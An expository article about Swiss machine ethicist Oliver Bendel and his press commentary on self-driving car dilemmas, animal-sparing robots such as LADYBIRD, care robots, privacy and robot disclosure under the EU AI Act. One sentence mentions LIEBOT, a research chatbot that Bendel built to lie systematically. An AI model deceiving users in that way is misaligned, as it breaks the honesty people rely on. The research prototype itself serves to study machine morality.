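# Oliver Bendel as a commentator on AI and robots in Swiss and German media

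## Who Oliver Bendel is and how the press presents him

Oliver Bendel is a professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). He works on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence and builds small machines to try out his ideas. Swiss and German journalists have consulted him since at least 2014 on self-driving cars, care robots, sex robots, chatbots and, more recently, humanoid robots.

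Bendel was born in Ulm, in southern Germany, in 1968. According to *Scientist*, the biography on his own website, he studied philosophy, German philology and information science at the University of Konstanz and then took a doctorate at the University of St. Gallen. According to another page of the site, *IEEE Honors Pioneering Work in AI Ethics*, he had planned a dissertation on learning portals but switched to chatbots and voice assistants for learners, having experimented with dialogue systems since 1996. The thesis also covered early social robots, which are built to interact with people or animals, for example by speech, gaze or gesture. After posts in e-learning and at a Fraunhofer research institute in Dortmund, he became a professor at the FHNW in April 2009. An interview on the film-education site kinofenster.de, *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, gives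 the same dates, though interviewees often supply such notes themselves. From September 2026 to August 2027 he is a visiting scholar at the University of Potsdam.

The biography also lists affiliations that bear on his public positions. He belongs to Animal Rights Switzerland and the Freethinkers Association of Switzerland, and he sits on the board of trustees of the Daimler and Benz Foundation. The foundation role is relevant to his comments on cars, although his remarks about the car industry have been sceptical.

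### Three fields and a method

Bendel works in three fields that newspapers tend to conflate. Information ethics is the study of moral questions raised by information technology, such as privacy and control over one's own data. In a 2014 interview with Nathalie Baumann, who works in communications at the FHNW, he gave Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency as the obvious example, since they involve surveillance, privacy and whistleblowing. Robot ethics deals with the moral questions that arise from making and using robots, such as whether a nursing home may leave a resident alone with one. Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can give machines moral rules, and its researchers build machines to find out.

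Definitions differ, and some authors count robot ethics as part of machine ethics. Bendel draws his own line in *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Bendel, 2016), his written answers to a committee of the German parliament. Machine ethics treats the robot as a subject of morality, which makes decisions with moral consequences. Information ethics, medical ethics and the ethics of technology are concerned mainly with people as objects of morality, who are affected by the use of robots. For example, when a car brakes for a deer, which rule it should follow is a matter for machine ethics, while who may see its camera footage is a matter for information ethics.

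In their chapter on social robots, *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, Bendel and Kreis go beyond ethics and draw on the philosophy of mind to ask under what conditions anyone would ascribe consciousness to a machine, and what would follow for its moral status. Bendel told an interviewer for Teachtoday's *The moral of the machine* that he uses the term "machine morality" much as he uses "artificial intelligence". In his view, existing machines have no consciousness, will or empathy, and their morality is a simulation of human morality, in the form of rules that someone has justified on moral grounds.

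That sets a rather low threshold for a "moral machine" and gives considerable weight to the designer's reasons. Emergency braking systems already stop for wild animals, as Bendel pointed out to the parliamentary committee, but their programmers may have wanted only to prevent damage to the car and injuries to passengers. He regards such a decision as morally relevant but not morally intended. Two cars could therefore behave identically while only one followed a moral rule.

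His main tool for making the reasons visible is the annotated decision tree, a diagram of yes/no questions with the moral reason for each written beside it. A machine uses sensor data to answer the questions, which may concern an object's size, distance or age, and ends at one of several actions that the designer fixed in advance. Because the reasons are written down, a critic can dispute a particular assumption instead of the machine as a whole. He used such trees for what he calls simple moral machines, which follow a few fixed moral rules in a narrow setting. The example that journalists pick up most readily is LADYBIRD, his design for a vacuum robot that spares insects.

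*Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*, an announcement on his website, gives the fullest account of his method. In information ethics and robot ethics, he first describes in technical terms what a system does, which data it processes and what effects it has, before turning to privacy, responsibility or well-being. In machine ethics, he also formulates a moral rule, builds a prototype that follows it, tests the prototype, and revisits the rule in light of what went wrong. The prototypes include GOODBOT, a chatbot meant to respond suitably to users in distress, and LIEBOT, which lies systematically.

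Building a machine can show that a rule can be put into practice and where it breaks down, but not that the rule is a good one. According to the announcement, normative claims do not follow from description alone. The tests can also be small. WhereIsIt, a voice assistant to help blind people find mislaid objects, was a bachelor's thesis that Bendel initiated and Damian Huckele carried out between March and August 2026. Twelve participants completed 84.4 percent of the tasks, some of them with help, and real-world trials with blind users were still to come. This is respectable evidence for a prototype, but it wouldn't support claims about how people in general will live with such machines, which is what reporters usually want to know.

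### How his views reach the public

The blog of his institute at the FHNW reported his press work item by item in early 2016, so those months give a good picture of it. The table is based on Straumann (2016), *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse*, and the blog's other posts from those weeks. Here and below, the wording of these newspaper pieces comes from the blog's excerpts and summaries.

| Publication, 2016 | Form | Subject |
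|---|---|---|
| *SonntagsZeitung*, 7 February | Article with several experts | Self-driving cars |
| *20 Minuten*, February | Short quotation | Robots and jobs |
| *Strom*, issue 1 | Article with three interviewees | Care robots |
| *Der Spiegel*, 27 February | Quotation in a cover story | Self-driving cars |
| *St. Galler Tagblatt*, 3 March | Quotation taken over from *Der Spiegel* | Self-driving cars |
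| *Rheinische Post*, 10 March | Short quotation | Social robots |
| *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, 12 March | Full-page interview | Self-driving cars and other topics |
| *Der Sonntag*, 13 March | Interview | Self-driving cars |

The form of an article affects how Bendel's message comes across. In the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, he had room to explain that he does not oppose self-driving cars as such, only their use for decisions about human lives. The *Tagblatt* repeated his warning from *Der Spiegel* that it would be "fatal" to leave complex moral decisions to machines.

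Articles that quote several experts, unlike interviews, let one expert qualify what another says. *20 Minuten* asked Bendel whether robots would take people's jobs. He said they could gradually replace everything to do with manual work, and that office jobs were also at risk according to a World Economic Forum study. Hannes Lubich, a computer scientist at the FHNW, told the same paper that such estimates vary widely, that simple linear forecasts are inadequate for changes of this kind, and that people often use the figures as a wake-up call or to back political demands. Lubich's answer was more careful. Bendel was passing on other people's numbers on a subject outside the area in which he builds and tests.

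Bendel also writes for general readers. *Die Moral in der Maschine*, a book published by the online magazine Telepolis in February 2016, collects his pieces from 2012 to 2016 that had appeared in Swiss and German newspapers, magazines and websites. He writes there as an advocate for his discipline as well as a commentator. In one popular article he argues that taming fully autonomous machines is the only option left, because a ban might stifle innovation or prove unenforceable, and permitting them and then restricting them is a contradiction in terms. This argument is too quick, since legislators restrict cars and medicines without contradiction, and Bendel himself has called for limits on what machines may decide. For specialist and policy readers, he has written about care robots in a welfare journal and about machine ethics as a discipline in APuZ (2018), a periodical of Germany's Federal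 Agency for Civic Education. In the same issue, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn discussed whether machines can and should act morally.

Parliamentary hearings give him the most space and the widest range of questions. The Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda held an expert discussion on robotics on 22 June 2016, with a questionnaire that covered topics from industrial policy to liability law. Bendel answered every question in writing. He suggested a quota for robots in companies and a basic income financed from the profits of automation. He wanted an ethics commission that gave theologians a smaller role than such bodies usually do, a view that fits his membership of the Freethinkers. On liability, he wrote that he had to hold back because he was not a legal scholar, but he proposed that politicians and managers should bear more responsibility than programmers. Newspapers have quoted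 little of this and mostly quote him on moral dilemmas.

Bendel complained to the committee that German universities hardly knew or supported machine ethics and robot ethics, while the media covered both widely. This helps to explain why reporters kept calling him, since demand for specialists was high and there were few of them.

### From business informatics to "robot whisperer"

The oldest and plainest labels for Bendel are in the biographical note to Baumann's 2014 interview, which calls him a philosopher and *Wirtschaftsinformatiker*, a scholar of business informatics (the study of information systems in organisations). His own author notes use nearly the same words. The one to Bendel (2019), in *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht*, describes him as a "studied philosopher" with a doctorate in business informatics. The pairing matters to him. He admitted to Baumann that as an ethicist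 he often sees the risks first, but added that as an informatics scholar he also sees the benefits. Newspapers that present him only as an ethicist are likely to get more about the risks from him.

The university's blog was calling Oliver Bendel a "machine ethicist" by 2 June 2014, when it used the term in FHNW's *Für wen bremst das Roboterauto?* (2014), a pointer to an article on computerworld.ch. He told the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* in March 2016, "I am a machine ethicist myself", and Raukamp repeats this self-description by presenting him as a *Maschinenethiker* in *Maschinenethik*, an interview for the magazine *Mac Life*. *Der Spiegel* called him a "specialist in machine ethics" and cast him as a critic who distrusts the industry's optimism, although the term would apply equally well to someone who builds machines.

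The journalist Dorothee Krings introduced Bendel as "one of the leading machine ethicists" in the *Rheinische Post* of 10 March 2016. That may well have been fair for German-speaking Europe, but the group was small; Straumann had noted that February that most people in the field worked in the United States. Krings used the label to support a prediction she quoted from him, that in 20 years robots would really live among us and that we would talk to them and love them. This is a forecast about technology and markets, and expertise in moral rules for machines gives him little authority on those subjects. The article also included a proposal from his own field. Borrowing the alienation effect (*V-Effekt*) from Brecht's theatre, he suggested that a robot should pause now and then and remind people that it is only a machine.

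"Philosopher of technology" is again his own choice. According to the Potsdam announcement, he "considers himself" one. The Daimler und Benz Stiftung, on whose board he sits, calls him an "economic informatics specialist and technological philosopher" in *Generative artificial intelligence and the true, the good, and the beautiful*, a notice of one of his lectures. *About Robophilosophy*, on his website, goes further and uses "robot philosopher". He had already called himself a "philosopher" for years, so only the emphasis has changed. The new emphasis suits a commentator whose subjects now extend well beyond machines with built-in moral rules.

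The nickname "Swiss robot whisperer" appears in the English caption to a *Tages-Anzeiger* photograph by Jaudas (2026), in *Oliver Bendel*, on the website of the Swiss Press Award. The press coined it, and Bendel uses nothing similar in his own notes about himself. The photograph shows a small educational robot, Alpha Mini, with Bendel in the background. The nickname recalls a horse whisperer, who has a special rapport with a creature that has a mind, but Bendel holds that robots have no minds. He told Teachtoday that in his opinion they will never have feelings, because feelings need a biochemical basis. The nickname makes him seem a curiosity, although the caption also correctly describes his work testing moral algorithms and developing prototypes.

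The same caption gives his title as "Professor of Machine Ethics". The FHNW staff directory lists him as a lecturer at the Institute for Information Systems, and his 2019 author note gives his professorship as one in business informatics, with machine ethics among four areas of focus. Straumann's 2016 post on the *Strom* article made a similar mistake by including information ethics and machine ethics in Bendel's title.

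When Teachtoday's interviewer, Martin Daßinnies, asked Bendel when he had last done something immoral, he said that he often does immoral things, both in his own view and in that of others. An ethicist "needn't be good", he said, just as a physician needn't be healthy, because one deals with the topic professionally. He thereby declines the role of moral authority that the press likes to give ethicists, and asks readers to judge his arguments rather than his character. The comparison with medicine is limited, because a physician's advice can be tested by whether patients get better, while an ethicist's can be judged only by the reasons given for it, which editors cut first when they reduce an interview to a sentence. Bendel's professional detachment doesn't keep him from giving verdicts. Asked later in the interview how a self-driving car should decide between life and death, he replied that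 it "should not decide".

### What the record leaves out

Much of the easily available information about these appearances comes from Bendel himself. Straumann's ten posts for the university about his press coverage, dated 17 February to 17 March 2016, all name maschinenethik.net or informationsethik.net as their source. Bendel lists both addresses among his own in the 2019 author note, so the posts are not an independent record. He has an obvious interest in recording articles that quote him, but none in recording those that quote someone else.

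His current website, robophilosophy.com, refers to him in the third person, which can make a self-report look like news. One post reports an interview with *Playboy* in July 2025. Another, *Queering Sex Robots*, criticizes a 2026 journal article for not citing him. A third, "From Machine Ethics to EU Law", recalls a talk he gave in Brussels on 8 September 2016, in which he presented a chatbot that kept telling users it was a machine. The post discusses the talk alongside Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The talk took place, and the idea was early, but the post offers no evidence that the talk influenced the law. Four other people spoke in the same session.

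This kind of record-keeping is not unusual. The University of Lucerne's *Tages-Anzeiger* (2026) is a notice that its ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger had spoken to that newspaper about the dangers of AI, and the Media Change & Innovation Division's *MCI in the Media* is labelled a "selection" of its members' appearances. Such records can show that an interview took place, but not whether reporters turn to Bendel more often than to Kirchschlaeger or Misselhorn, or whether he has become more or less prominent over the years. Answering those questions would require searching a newspaper archive in the same way for each name.

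Some evidence of Bendel's reach comes from people with no stake in his reputation. *Peppers Augen* (Habeck, 2017), an essay on whether robots have a gender, draws on an interview Bendel gave to a Danish newspaper. Robert Habeck, a Green politician and later Germany's vice-chancellor, introduces him there simply as someone who does research on the morality of machines.

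## Self-driving cars and decisions about human lives

Between 7 February and 13 March 2016, five Swiss and German newspapers and magazines published Bendel's views on self-driving cars. Carmakers were showing prototypes, Google wanted to build cars without a steering wheel, and journalists were asking what a self-driving car should do if it could not avoid hitting someone. Bendel answered that the car should not make that choice, and that self-driving cars should stay out of cities for now.

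### Five articles in five weeks

Joachim Laukenmann's article in the *SonntagsZeitung*, headlined "When the algorithm decides over life and death", came with a drawing of a car whose brakes have failed. According to Straumann's summary, Bendel advised against letting machines decide whether people live or die, and warned against relying one-sidedly on particular ethical theories. Klaus Schartel, who headed a legal department at Daimler, reached much the same conclusion on legal grounds, saying that German law does not allow a manufacturer to program a car to decide for one person and thereby against another. Sabine Gless, a Basel law professor, added that self-driving cars would require new concepts of liability.

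In *Der Spiegel*'s cover story of 27 February, the Daimler board member Wolfgang Bernhard said of the robot-car business that "we can't leave that to Google". His chief executive, Dieter Zetsche, hoped that Daimler would escape the fate of Kodak and other firms swept away by new technology. Sebastian Thrun, a Google researcher and pioneer of the field, recalled that hundreds of people had tried to convince him that nobody could build a driverless car. While these men discussed whether the car would come and who would sell it, Bendel discussed whether the public would want it, which he thought depended partly on answering the ethical questions to citizens' satisfaction.

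In the *St. Galler Tagblatt* of 3 March, Bruno Knellwolf repeated the doubts from *Der Spiegel* and contrasted them with the view of Lotta Jakobsson of Volvo. She told him at the Geneva Motor Show that people lacked experience with automated driving and that attitudes would change in five to ten years.

Bendel's reasons appeared only in the two interviews. Werner Ludwig's interview, published in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* on 12 March, was headlined "Human lives are not a quantity to calculate with". In it, Bendel said that he found it "hardly acceptable" for machines to decide about human lives, and that he worked on avoiding collisions with animals instead. His practical demands appeared a day later in René Zipperlen's interview for *Der Sonntag*. Bendel wanted "hybrid" cars in which people can still intervene, and he called Google's plan to remove the wheel and pedals a mistake because "it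 makes us powerless". He would allow automated cars between cities, on straight routes such as motorways, but ban them in city traffic "at the moment" because cities are too complicated.

### Why the machine faces a question that the driver does not

Bendel told Zipperlen that a driver in an accident may face no moral question, because everything happens too fast for anything but reflexes. A computer can evaluate many observations in the same instant and choose between driving on, swerving and braking. On this argument, the computer raises a moral question that the driver did not face, because somebody has to decide in advance how it will choose.

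In *Der Roboter im Roboter*, an essay for the magazine *swissfuture* in the same year, Bendel addressed the argument, made by some engineers, that the car will simply brake. He accepted that brakes seldom fail but pointed out that even full braking often comes too late. He wrote that a desperate driver wrenches the wheel round or suddenly sees a way out, whereas a machine compares the options and selects one. He did not want cars to make life-and-death decisions this way. He wrote that a road is not a battlefield and that machines that let the girl live and kill the pensioner have no business there. He also rejected the use of a random generator. Frank Rinderknecht, head of the Swiss concept-car firm Rinspeed, had suggested an "intuitive machine" to him, and Bendel said only that one could think about it.

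Bendel was familiar with the approach he rejected, because one of his own students had devised a formula for it. In *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (ict, 2013), he wrote that the car would weight and calculate the possible outcomes of an accident and choose the one with the least damage and the least danger to life and limb. He expressed only a mild reservation in that article, leaving open whether the people affected would always be able to accept the result. In *Digital ethics*, an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m from late 2023 or after, he dated the formula to 2012 and said that he had advised against using it. It could "quantify and qualify", meaning that it could count people and also grade them.

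Counting potential victims and ranking them by traits such as age call for separate objections. Few people would defend a car that prefers the young to the old, but many would defend one that hits one person rather than five. In his June 2016 answers to a German parliamentary committee, Bendel wrote that merely choosing the smallest number of victims would not always be the best solution, and that it is not right in principle to decide for the good of the group at the expense of individuals. He added that utilitarian rules, which judge actions by their overall benefit, partly conflict with continental European feeling. Even if they do, that does not show the feeling is right, and he gave the committee no case in which counting leads to the wrong decision.

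### Simple moral machines

Bendel builds machines that follow moral rules, but he wants to keep them away from the gravest moral decisions because he thinks they can follow such rules well only in narrow settings. His 2016 conference paper *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* contrasts simple moral machines with complex ones, which have to master a large number of morally charged situations. His examples of complex machines are cars in accidents involving people and military drones that kill. He offers the two terms for orientation and draws no strict line between them.

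A designer can also make a complex machine simple by restricting its task. A camera drone becomes a simple moral machine if its only moral rule is not to photograph people, and so does a wind turbine if it stops for approaching birds. In Bendel's view, the same is true of a car that always brakes for humans and distinguishes only among animals.

To draw up an annotated decision tree, the designer first specifies the machine, the task and the goal, such as saving lives or avoiding injuries, then the possible actions, and finally the questions that lead to them. The designer may include reasons of cost or operational safety alongside moral ones. Bendel recommends 10 to 20 questions at most, and the machine must be able to answer them all.

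His decision tree for a car begins by checking for objects less than 40 metres ahead. If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the car should avoid larger species and give rare ones special consideration, but it ignores insects and molluscs, since braking for them would defeat the purpose of driving. Bendel notes that a formula should replace the fixed distance. Forty metres can be too short at higher speeds, since a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 48 metres from 100 km/h.

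The best-known of these designs is LADYBIRD, a vacuum robot. Bendel (2017) explains in *LADYBIRD* that it would recognize a ladybird using colour sensors that look for red or yellow, pattern recognition that measures the dots, and image recognition that identifies the whole animal. It needs all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots. The robot follows a decision tree to check whether something lies in its path, whether it is an animal and how big it is. It stops for a ladybird but carries on for a cat, which is in no danger from the suction. Bendel published the design study in 2014 and in January 2017 advertised a student project to build a prototype. A later project, HAPPY HEDGEHOG, applied the idea to hedgehogs, which robot mowers injure and kill. It combines thermal imaging with image recognition, according to *Robots that Spare Animals* on his website.

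The robot vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD shows how much a designer decides even in a small decision tree. In nic.at's interview *Robot ethics* (2020), the philosopher Janina Loh used it to argue that technology is never neutral, because the robot looks out for ladybirds but not for spiders. Bendel would probably agree. He calls the moral assumptions in the tree "crude and simple" and says that not everyone has to share them, since manufacturers can offer different devices and owners can choose one that suits their own morality, much as they choose fair-trade coffee. This defence is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car, because the pedestrian in front of the car had no part in buying it.

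In the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, Bendel wondered whether one could build cars that brake for the last frog of its species, "of course only if nobody is driving behind". The decision tree below is a reconstruction based on that remark and his published tree for cars, and was not drawn by Bendel himself.

| Question | If yes | If no | Reason written beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is something in the lane within braking distance? | Go to 2 | Drive on | Safety: the car acts only on a hazard it can still avoid |
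| 2. Is it a person? | Emergency stop | Go to 3 | Morality: human life comes first, whoever the person is |
| 3. Is it an animal of a species near extinction? | Go to 4 | Apply the usual rules for animals and objects | Morality: nobody can bring a species back |
| 4. Is a vehicle following too closely to stop? | Drive on | Brake | Morality: saving an animal does not justify endangering people |

The third question has to be about a species near extinction, because no sensor can establish that a frog is the last of its kind, and Bendel's method excludes questions that the machine cannot answer. The second question is more awkward for him, because the car stops for a pedestrian without checking who is behind, although a hard stop can injure the people in the following car. Most of us would accept that priority, and traffic law expects drivers to keep their distance, but it still puts some people's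 safety ahead of others', and a designer has built it into a machine that Bendel counts as simple.

### Animals in the rulebooks

Bendel's interest in animals goes beyond avoiding the problem of decisions about human lives. In 2018 he told Digital Trends that machine ethics had so far dealt "almost exclusively" with automatic actions that affect people. According to *IEEE Honors Pioneering Work in AI Ethics*, he also criticised the draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, ethical guidelines for autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, for centring on humans. He asked for the interests of animals to count as well, and the IEEE took up the suggestion in 2017, according to the same article. The 2019 edition lists him among the contributors to its committee on classical ethics, and the IEEE has since given him a digital badge for the guidelines' tenth anniversary.

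The account comes from Bendel's own website, which does not quote the passage the IEEE adopted, so it is hard to judge how far the change went. The criticism was sound, because cars, mowers and turbines kill many animals, and in many of these cases an animal-friendly rule inconveniences people little. Bendel went further in a paper announced in *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026), proposing a separate discipline for designing and governing machines that encounter animals.

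### A car that cannot stop

If a self-driving car's brakes fail, it will still go somewhere, and its makers know this before they sell it. If they program it to stay in its lane, it will hit whoever is in the lane. Refusing to weigh lives is therefore also a rule about who gets hurt, so Bendel cannot avoid the problem by saying that the car should not decide.

The best reply is that not every rule compares people. Loh, for example, proposed that in a conflict the car should keep to its programmed path, no matter who or how many people are in the way. She argues that human dignity gives each person infinite value, and that adding infinite values does not produce a larger one, so two people are worth as much as ten. Under this rule, the car would not sacrifice anyone because of their age or because they are alone, and other road users could predict where it will go. Bendel could adopt the rule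 and still object to calculation, though he has not said in these interviews that he does. He would have to defend it as a rule that people chose when they could foresee its victims.

In Automobilwoche, a participant in ethics-council discussions described a case in which the rule is hard to apply. Three children run into the road, one in front of the left side of the car and two in front of the right. If the car doesn't steer, it hits all three. If it steers left, it hits fewer. The participant thought both choices were defensible, but noted that steering means counting and weighing human lives. The council reached no final solution.

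The case for steering is stronger than that suggests. The child on the left will be hit either way, so steering saves others without endangering anyone who was safe before. A blanket ban on weighing lives treats this like swerving onto a pavement and killing a bystander to save two people in the road, though one can favour the first and oppose the second. The 2017 rules of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving forbid distinctions by personal features such as age or sex and forbid setting victims off against one another. But they also say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which could permit steering in the first case. Bendel told ti&m that the commission "came to the same conclusion" as he had. It did agree with him about grading people, but it was more permissive about taking numbers into account.

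Bendel's demand for a steering wheel does not solve the problem either. If a driver can only react by reflex in the last second, handing back control then does not lead to a better decision. Bendel might well prefer it anyway, since nobody would then have planned the death. That view is coherent, but it means accepting the deaths of people whom a calculation would have saved.

Catrin Misselhorn, who wrote in the same issue of APuZ as Bendel, treats agency as a matter of degree in her wider work on machine ethics. In her view, a machine can act on something equivalent to moral reasons without having consciousness or free will. Bendel speaks more cautiously of simulated morality and limits the machine by limiting its task. Yet Misselhorn also holds that machines should not decide about the life and death of humans, and that people must keep responsibility in a substantial sense. The restriction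 therefore does not depend on a low opinion of what machines can do. Both believe that such decisions belong to people, and the runaway car tests that belief because people have to decide beforehand.

### Robotaxis since 2016

Bendel's other answer was to keep the cars where accidents are unlikely. Companies have since begun testing or planning services in large cities, though progress has been slower than the industry expected. IMO (2026), a University of St. Gallen report on robotaxis, cites forecasts from ten years ago that autonomous vehicles would be on public roads by 2020. It finds that they are still rare in Europe, while the United States and China are well ahead. In Germany, the digital industry's association Bitkom (2026) reported in August that Moia had been testing automated rides with passengers in Hamburg since mid-July and that Waymo was planning a commercial service in Munich.

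Bitkom also found that 56 percent of Germans would get into a self-driving taxi, which fits Jakobsson's 2016 forecast rather well. The result is harder to reconcile with Bendel's view that acceptance depends on satisfactory answers to the ethical questions, since philosophers are still arguing about the dilemmas. But willingness to take a ride is a weak measure of acceptance, and a fatal accident could change it quickly.

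Swiss law has adopted part of what Bendel wanted. Since March 2025, drivers on motorways may hand over control to an approved system if they stay ready to take it back. The rules also allow driverless vehicles on routes approved by the authorities, including routes in towns, if a control centre supervises them.

People have been able to book robotaxis in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, since 28 September 2026. *Robotaxis in Switzerland* (2026), a post on Bendel's website, describes three electric Nissans that serve four villages every afternoon, in ordinary traffic and with a safety driver on board. It compares them with the automated buses that ran in Sion from 2016, on virtual tracks and at no more than 20 km/h. The post predicts useful insights from the trial, says that "accidents should be expected" and raises the question of how the public will react. It does not repeat or withdraw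 Bendel's call for a ban in cities. He had limited that call to "at the moment", so he could drop it without contradicting himself, but he has not said what conditions would have to be met first.

Safety records are the obvious test of a ban, which protects pedestrians only if automated cars would hit more of them than human drivers do. Waymo's own figures for American cities show considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than with human drivers. If such results hold in European cities, the ban would lead to more deaths, and the rare dilemma would be a poor reason to keep it.

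Bendel has not changed his position on decisions about human lives. He told ti&m that "in some contexts, we shouldn't use autonomous systems at all", and he still wants cars to brake and swerve for hedgehogs and tortoises if that endangers nobody on the road. He has also taken up a more practical worry, that people could attack a car's sensors from outside. In March 2024, the magazine *ICTkommunikation* published his list of ten such attacks, which followed a 2020 student thesis he had commissioned. The thesis suggested that any 14-year-old girl could disable a self-driving car.

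## Care robots, sex robots and chatbots as partners

When journalists ask Bendel about care robots and sex robots, he talks mostly about closeness, privacy and attachment, because a care robot may share a room with the same person for years. He is more permissive about these robots than about self-driving cars, and he expects care robots to do some good as long as people stay involved.

### The care tandem

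A care robot supports or replaces human carers in tasks such as fetching medicine or lifting patients. In early 2016 the magazine *Strom* printed an article on such robots by Sarah Hadorn, who had interviewed Bendel, Heidrun Becker of the Swiss technology-assessment centre TA-SWISS, and Margrit Lüscher, the head of a dementia ward near Zurich. Bendel told her, "It takes a tandem: human and robot". According to Straumann's summary, this is because robots cannot provide the human closeness and warmth that patients need, and because a carer can step in quickly when a robot makes a mistake. A tandem could also relieve staff, lower a home's costs and be acceptable to the residents.

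In a 2019 article for a welfare journal, Bendel described in more detail what a robot lacks. Its hand gives off no warmth, and its touch lacks the "familiar-strange", his term for what makes another person's stroking feel different from one's own. It cannot replace the carer who spontaneously turns to someone and asks how they are. Patients who talk to it are, in a sense, talking to a wall. But it has strength and stamina, and it can spare carers the back injuries that come from lifting people. It can also fetch and carry all day, which would exhaust relatives, and Bendel counts this as a gain in the patient's autonomy. The bear-like Japanese robot Robear already worked in tandem with a carer, helping to lift and move patients.

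The tandem's weak point is its cost. Care robots are expensive, so a home is likely to save money only if its carers work fewer hours, but the tandem requires a carer within reach. In the same article, Bendel warned that carers might appear less often as robots became more available and sophisticated. He proposed no minimum staffing level or other rule to prevent this, and without one, a home that is short of money can gradually abandon the tandem.

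### A spy at the bedside

A care robot can gather data for years, while a surgical robot does so only during an operation. In *Der Spion im eigenen Haus*, an article for the magazine *IT for Health*, Bendel wrote that a care robot with good sensors and a good memory would become an all-knowing, uncanny companion. It would register how the patient feels and looks, what the family discusses and cooks, what is on television and which websites people open. He conceded that most health robots at the time did not do this, but thought they easily could. If they did, he expected the data to go to manufacturers, IT companies, health insurers and the police. He argued that even doctors should not know everything about their patients.

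Bendel advised people to mention robots in their advance directives, which state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. This is sensible, because someone with advanced dementia cannot meaningfully consent to a robot's camera. But a directive written today has to anticipate machines that nobody has built yet, and it does not protect visitors and roommates, whose conversations the robot also picks up.

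Bendel pointed out in 2019 that a care robot needs sensors to move its arms near people without hurting anyone, so the sensors cannot simply be removed. Restricting what the robot stores and sends is more promising. A robot that recognises faces to give the right pills to the right person does not need to keep a record of that person's moods, and Bendel warned that patients may withdraw if they know their moods are constantly being assessed.

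### Who should do the dirty work

Stephen Milford, a theologian and bioethicist at the University of Basel, divides the work between people and robots differently. Reinboth (2026) interviewed him for the magazine *Krautreporter* about whether robots should look after old people, in *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen*. Milford accepts machines that carry samples around a hospital or fold sheets, which he regards as ordinary tools. He objects to humanoid robots doing the "dirty work" of cleaning people who have lost control of their bodily functions. Developers want AIREC, one of the newest care robots, to change incontinence pads.

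Milford and Bendel both want robots to assist carers, not to care for people on their own. But Milford also rejects an arrangement in which robots take the "ugly part" of care and people the "nice part", which Bendel's tandem of robot and carer permits. Bendel credits robots with strength and people with warmth, and he wrote in 2019 that robots might one day wash and feed us. Milford sees washing someone as a form of closeness, in which the patient learns to be vulnerable in front of another person and the carer learns to help without embarrassment.

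Milford's conviction comes partly from an illness during which his wife nursed him, and he admits that this is unscientific. Reinboth asked what entitled him to tell people what they should want. He answered that patients' autonomy ranks first among the principles of biomedical ethics, but that societies sometimes override people's wishes for the better, as with seat belts and speed limits. The comparison is weak because those rules prevent deaths, whereas a woman who would rather have a machine clean her than a stranger is trying to avoid a humiliation that only she can judge. Bendel's own warning about disappearing carers offers a better argument for Milford's position, since a home that owns a care robot may stop offering anyone the choice. A right to a human carer would address that without forcing one on people who do not want one.

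Such a right is worth little if there are no carers. In ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026), the robotics professor Alexander König of the Technical University of Munich suggested that the choice may one day be "robots or no care at all". For patients facing that choice, Milford should compare the robot with no care. But König does not expect the big breakthrough before 2036, which leaves governments a decade to improve pay and recruitment.

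### A robot that interrupts itself

Bendel's 2016 forecast of life and love with robots also concerned the year 2036. It appeared in a *Rheinische Post* article that described two robot projects. Researchers in Bielefeld were preparing Nao, a robot 60 centimetres tall, to help immigrant children learn German. Researchers in Freiburg were working on Fritz, a frame with a comic-strip face whose mouth drooped at the corners when people turned away.

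Halfway through the forecast period, the prediction about love looks more accurate than the one about robots. According to ntv's *Die neue Intimität mit KI-Bots* (2026), millions of people now talk to AI partners and feel closeness, comfort and even infatuation. But these partners are software, and few people outside laboratories live with a robot that can do more than clean floors.

To counter too much attachment, Bendel proposed the alienation effect, in which the robot occasionally reminds the user that it is only a machine. The idea comes from Bertolt Brecht, who had his actors step out of their roles so that the audience would judge the play rather than become absorbed in it. Bendel applied the effect to care robots as well. According to *From Machine Ethics to EU Law* on his website, he asked at a robotics conference in November 2017, "Should the robot make clear that it's just a machine?"

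Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now settles part of that question by imposing a disclosure duty. The duty applies even though penalties for high-risk AI are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros (Feleppa, 2026, *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*). The Act does not cover a robot that a Swiss firm sells only to Swiss care homes, since Switzerland is outside the EU.

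The legal duty and the alienation effect differ in two ways. Providers have to tell people by the first interaction at the latest that they are dealing with a machine, and may then let the illusion continue, whereas Bendel wants the robot to keep breaking it. Providers also need not tell anyone if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. A plastic robot with a comic-strip face probably meets that test, so the duty may not apply to the machines Bendel had in mind. The law is meant for people who do not know that they are talking to a machine, while Bendel was thinking of people who know it and grow attached anyway.

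That problem is harder, and it isn't clear that reminders solve it. In the abstract for a 2026 talk in Montreal, Bendel cited the Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s, as proof that simple interactive systems can evoke emotional attachment. Children knew it wasn't alive in the way a hamster is. Brecht's audiences also knew they were in a theatre, so the alienation effect at least has the right target, because it counters absorption rather than false belief. But in the *Rheinische Post* Bendel offered no evidence that it works on affection. In dementia care it might do harm. Carers give patients Paro, a robot seal, to hold, and a seal that kept announcing that it was a machine would lose much of its value.

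### Small talk under stress

Bendel was part of the interdisciplinary team that wrote a study of social robots, empathy and emotions, which TA-SWISS published in 2021. Swiss politicians are likely to consult this study when they consider social robots.

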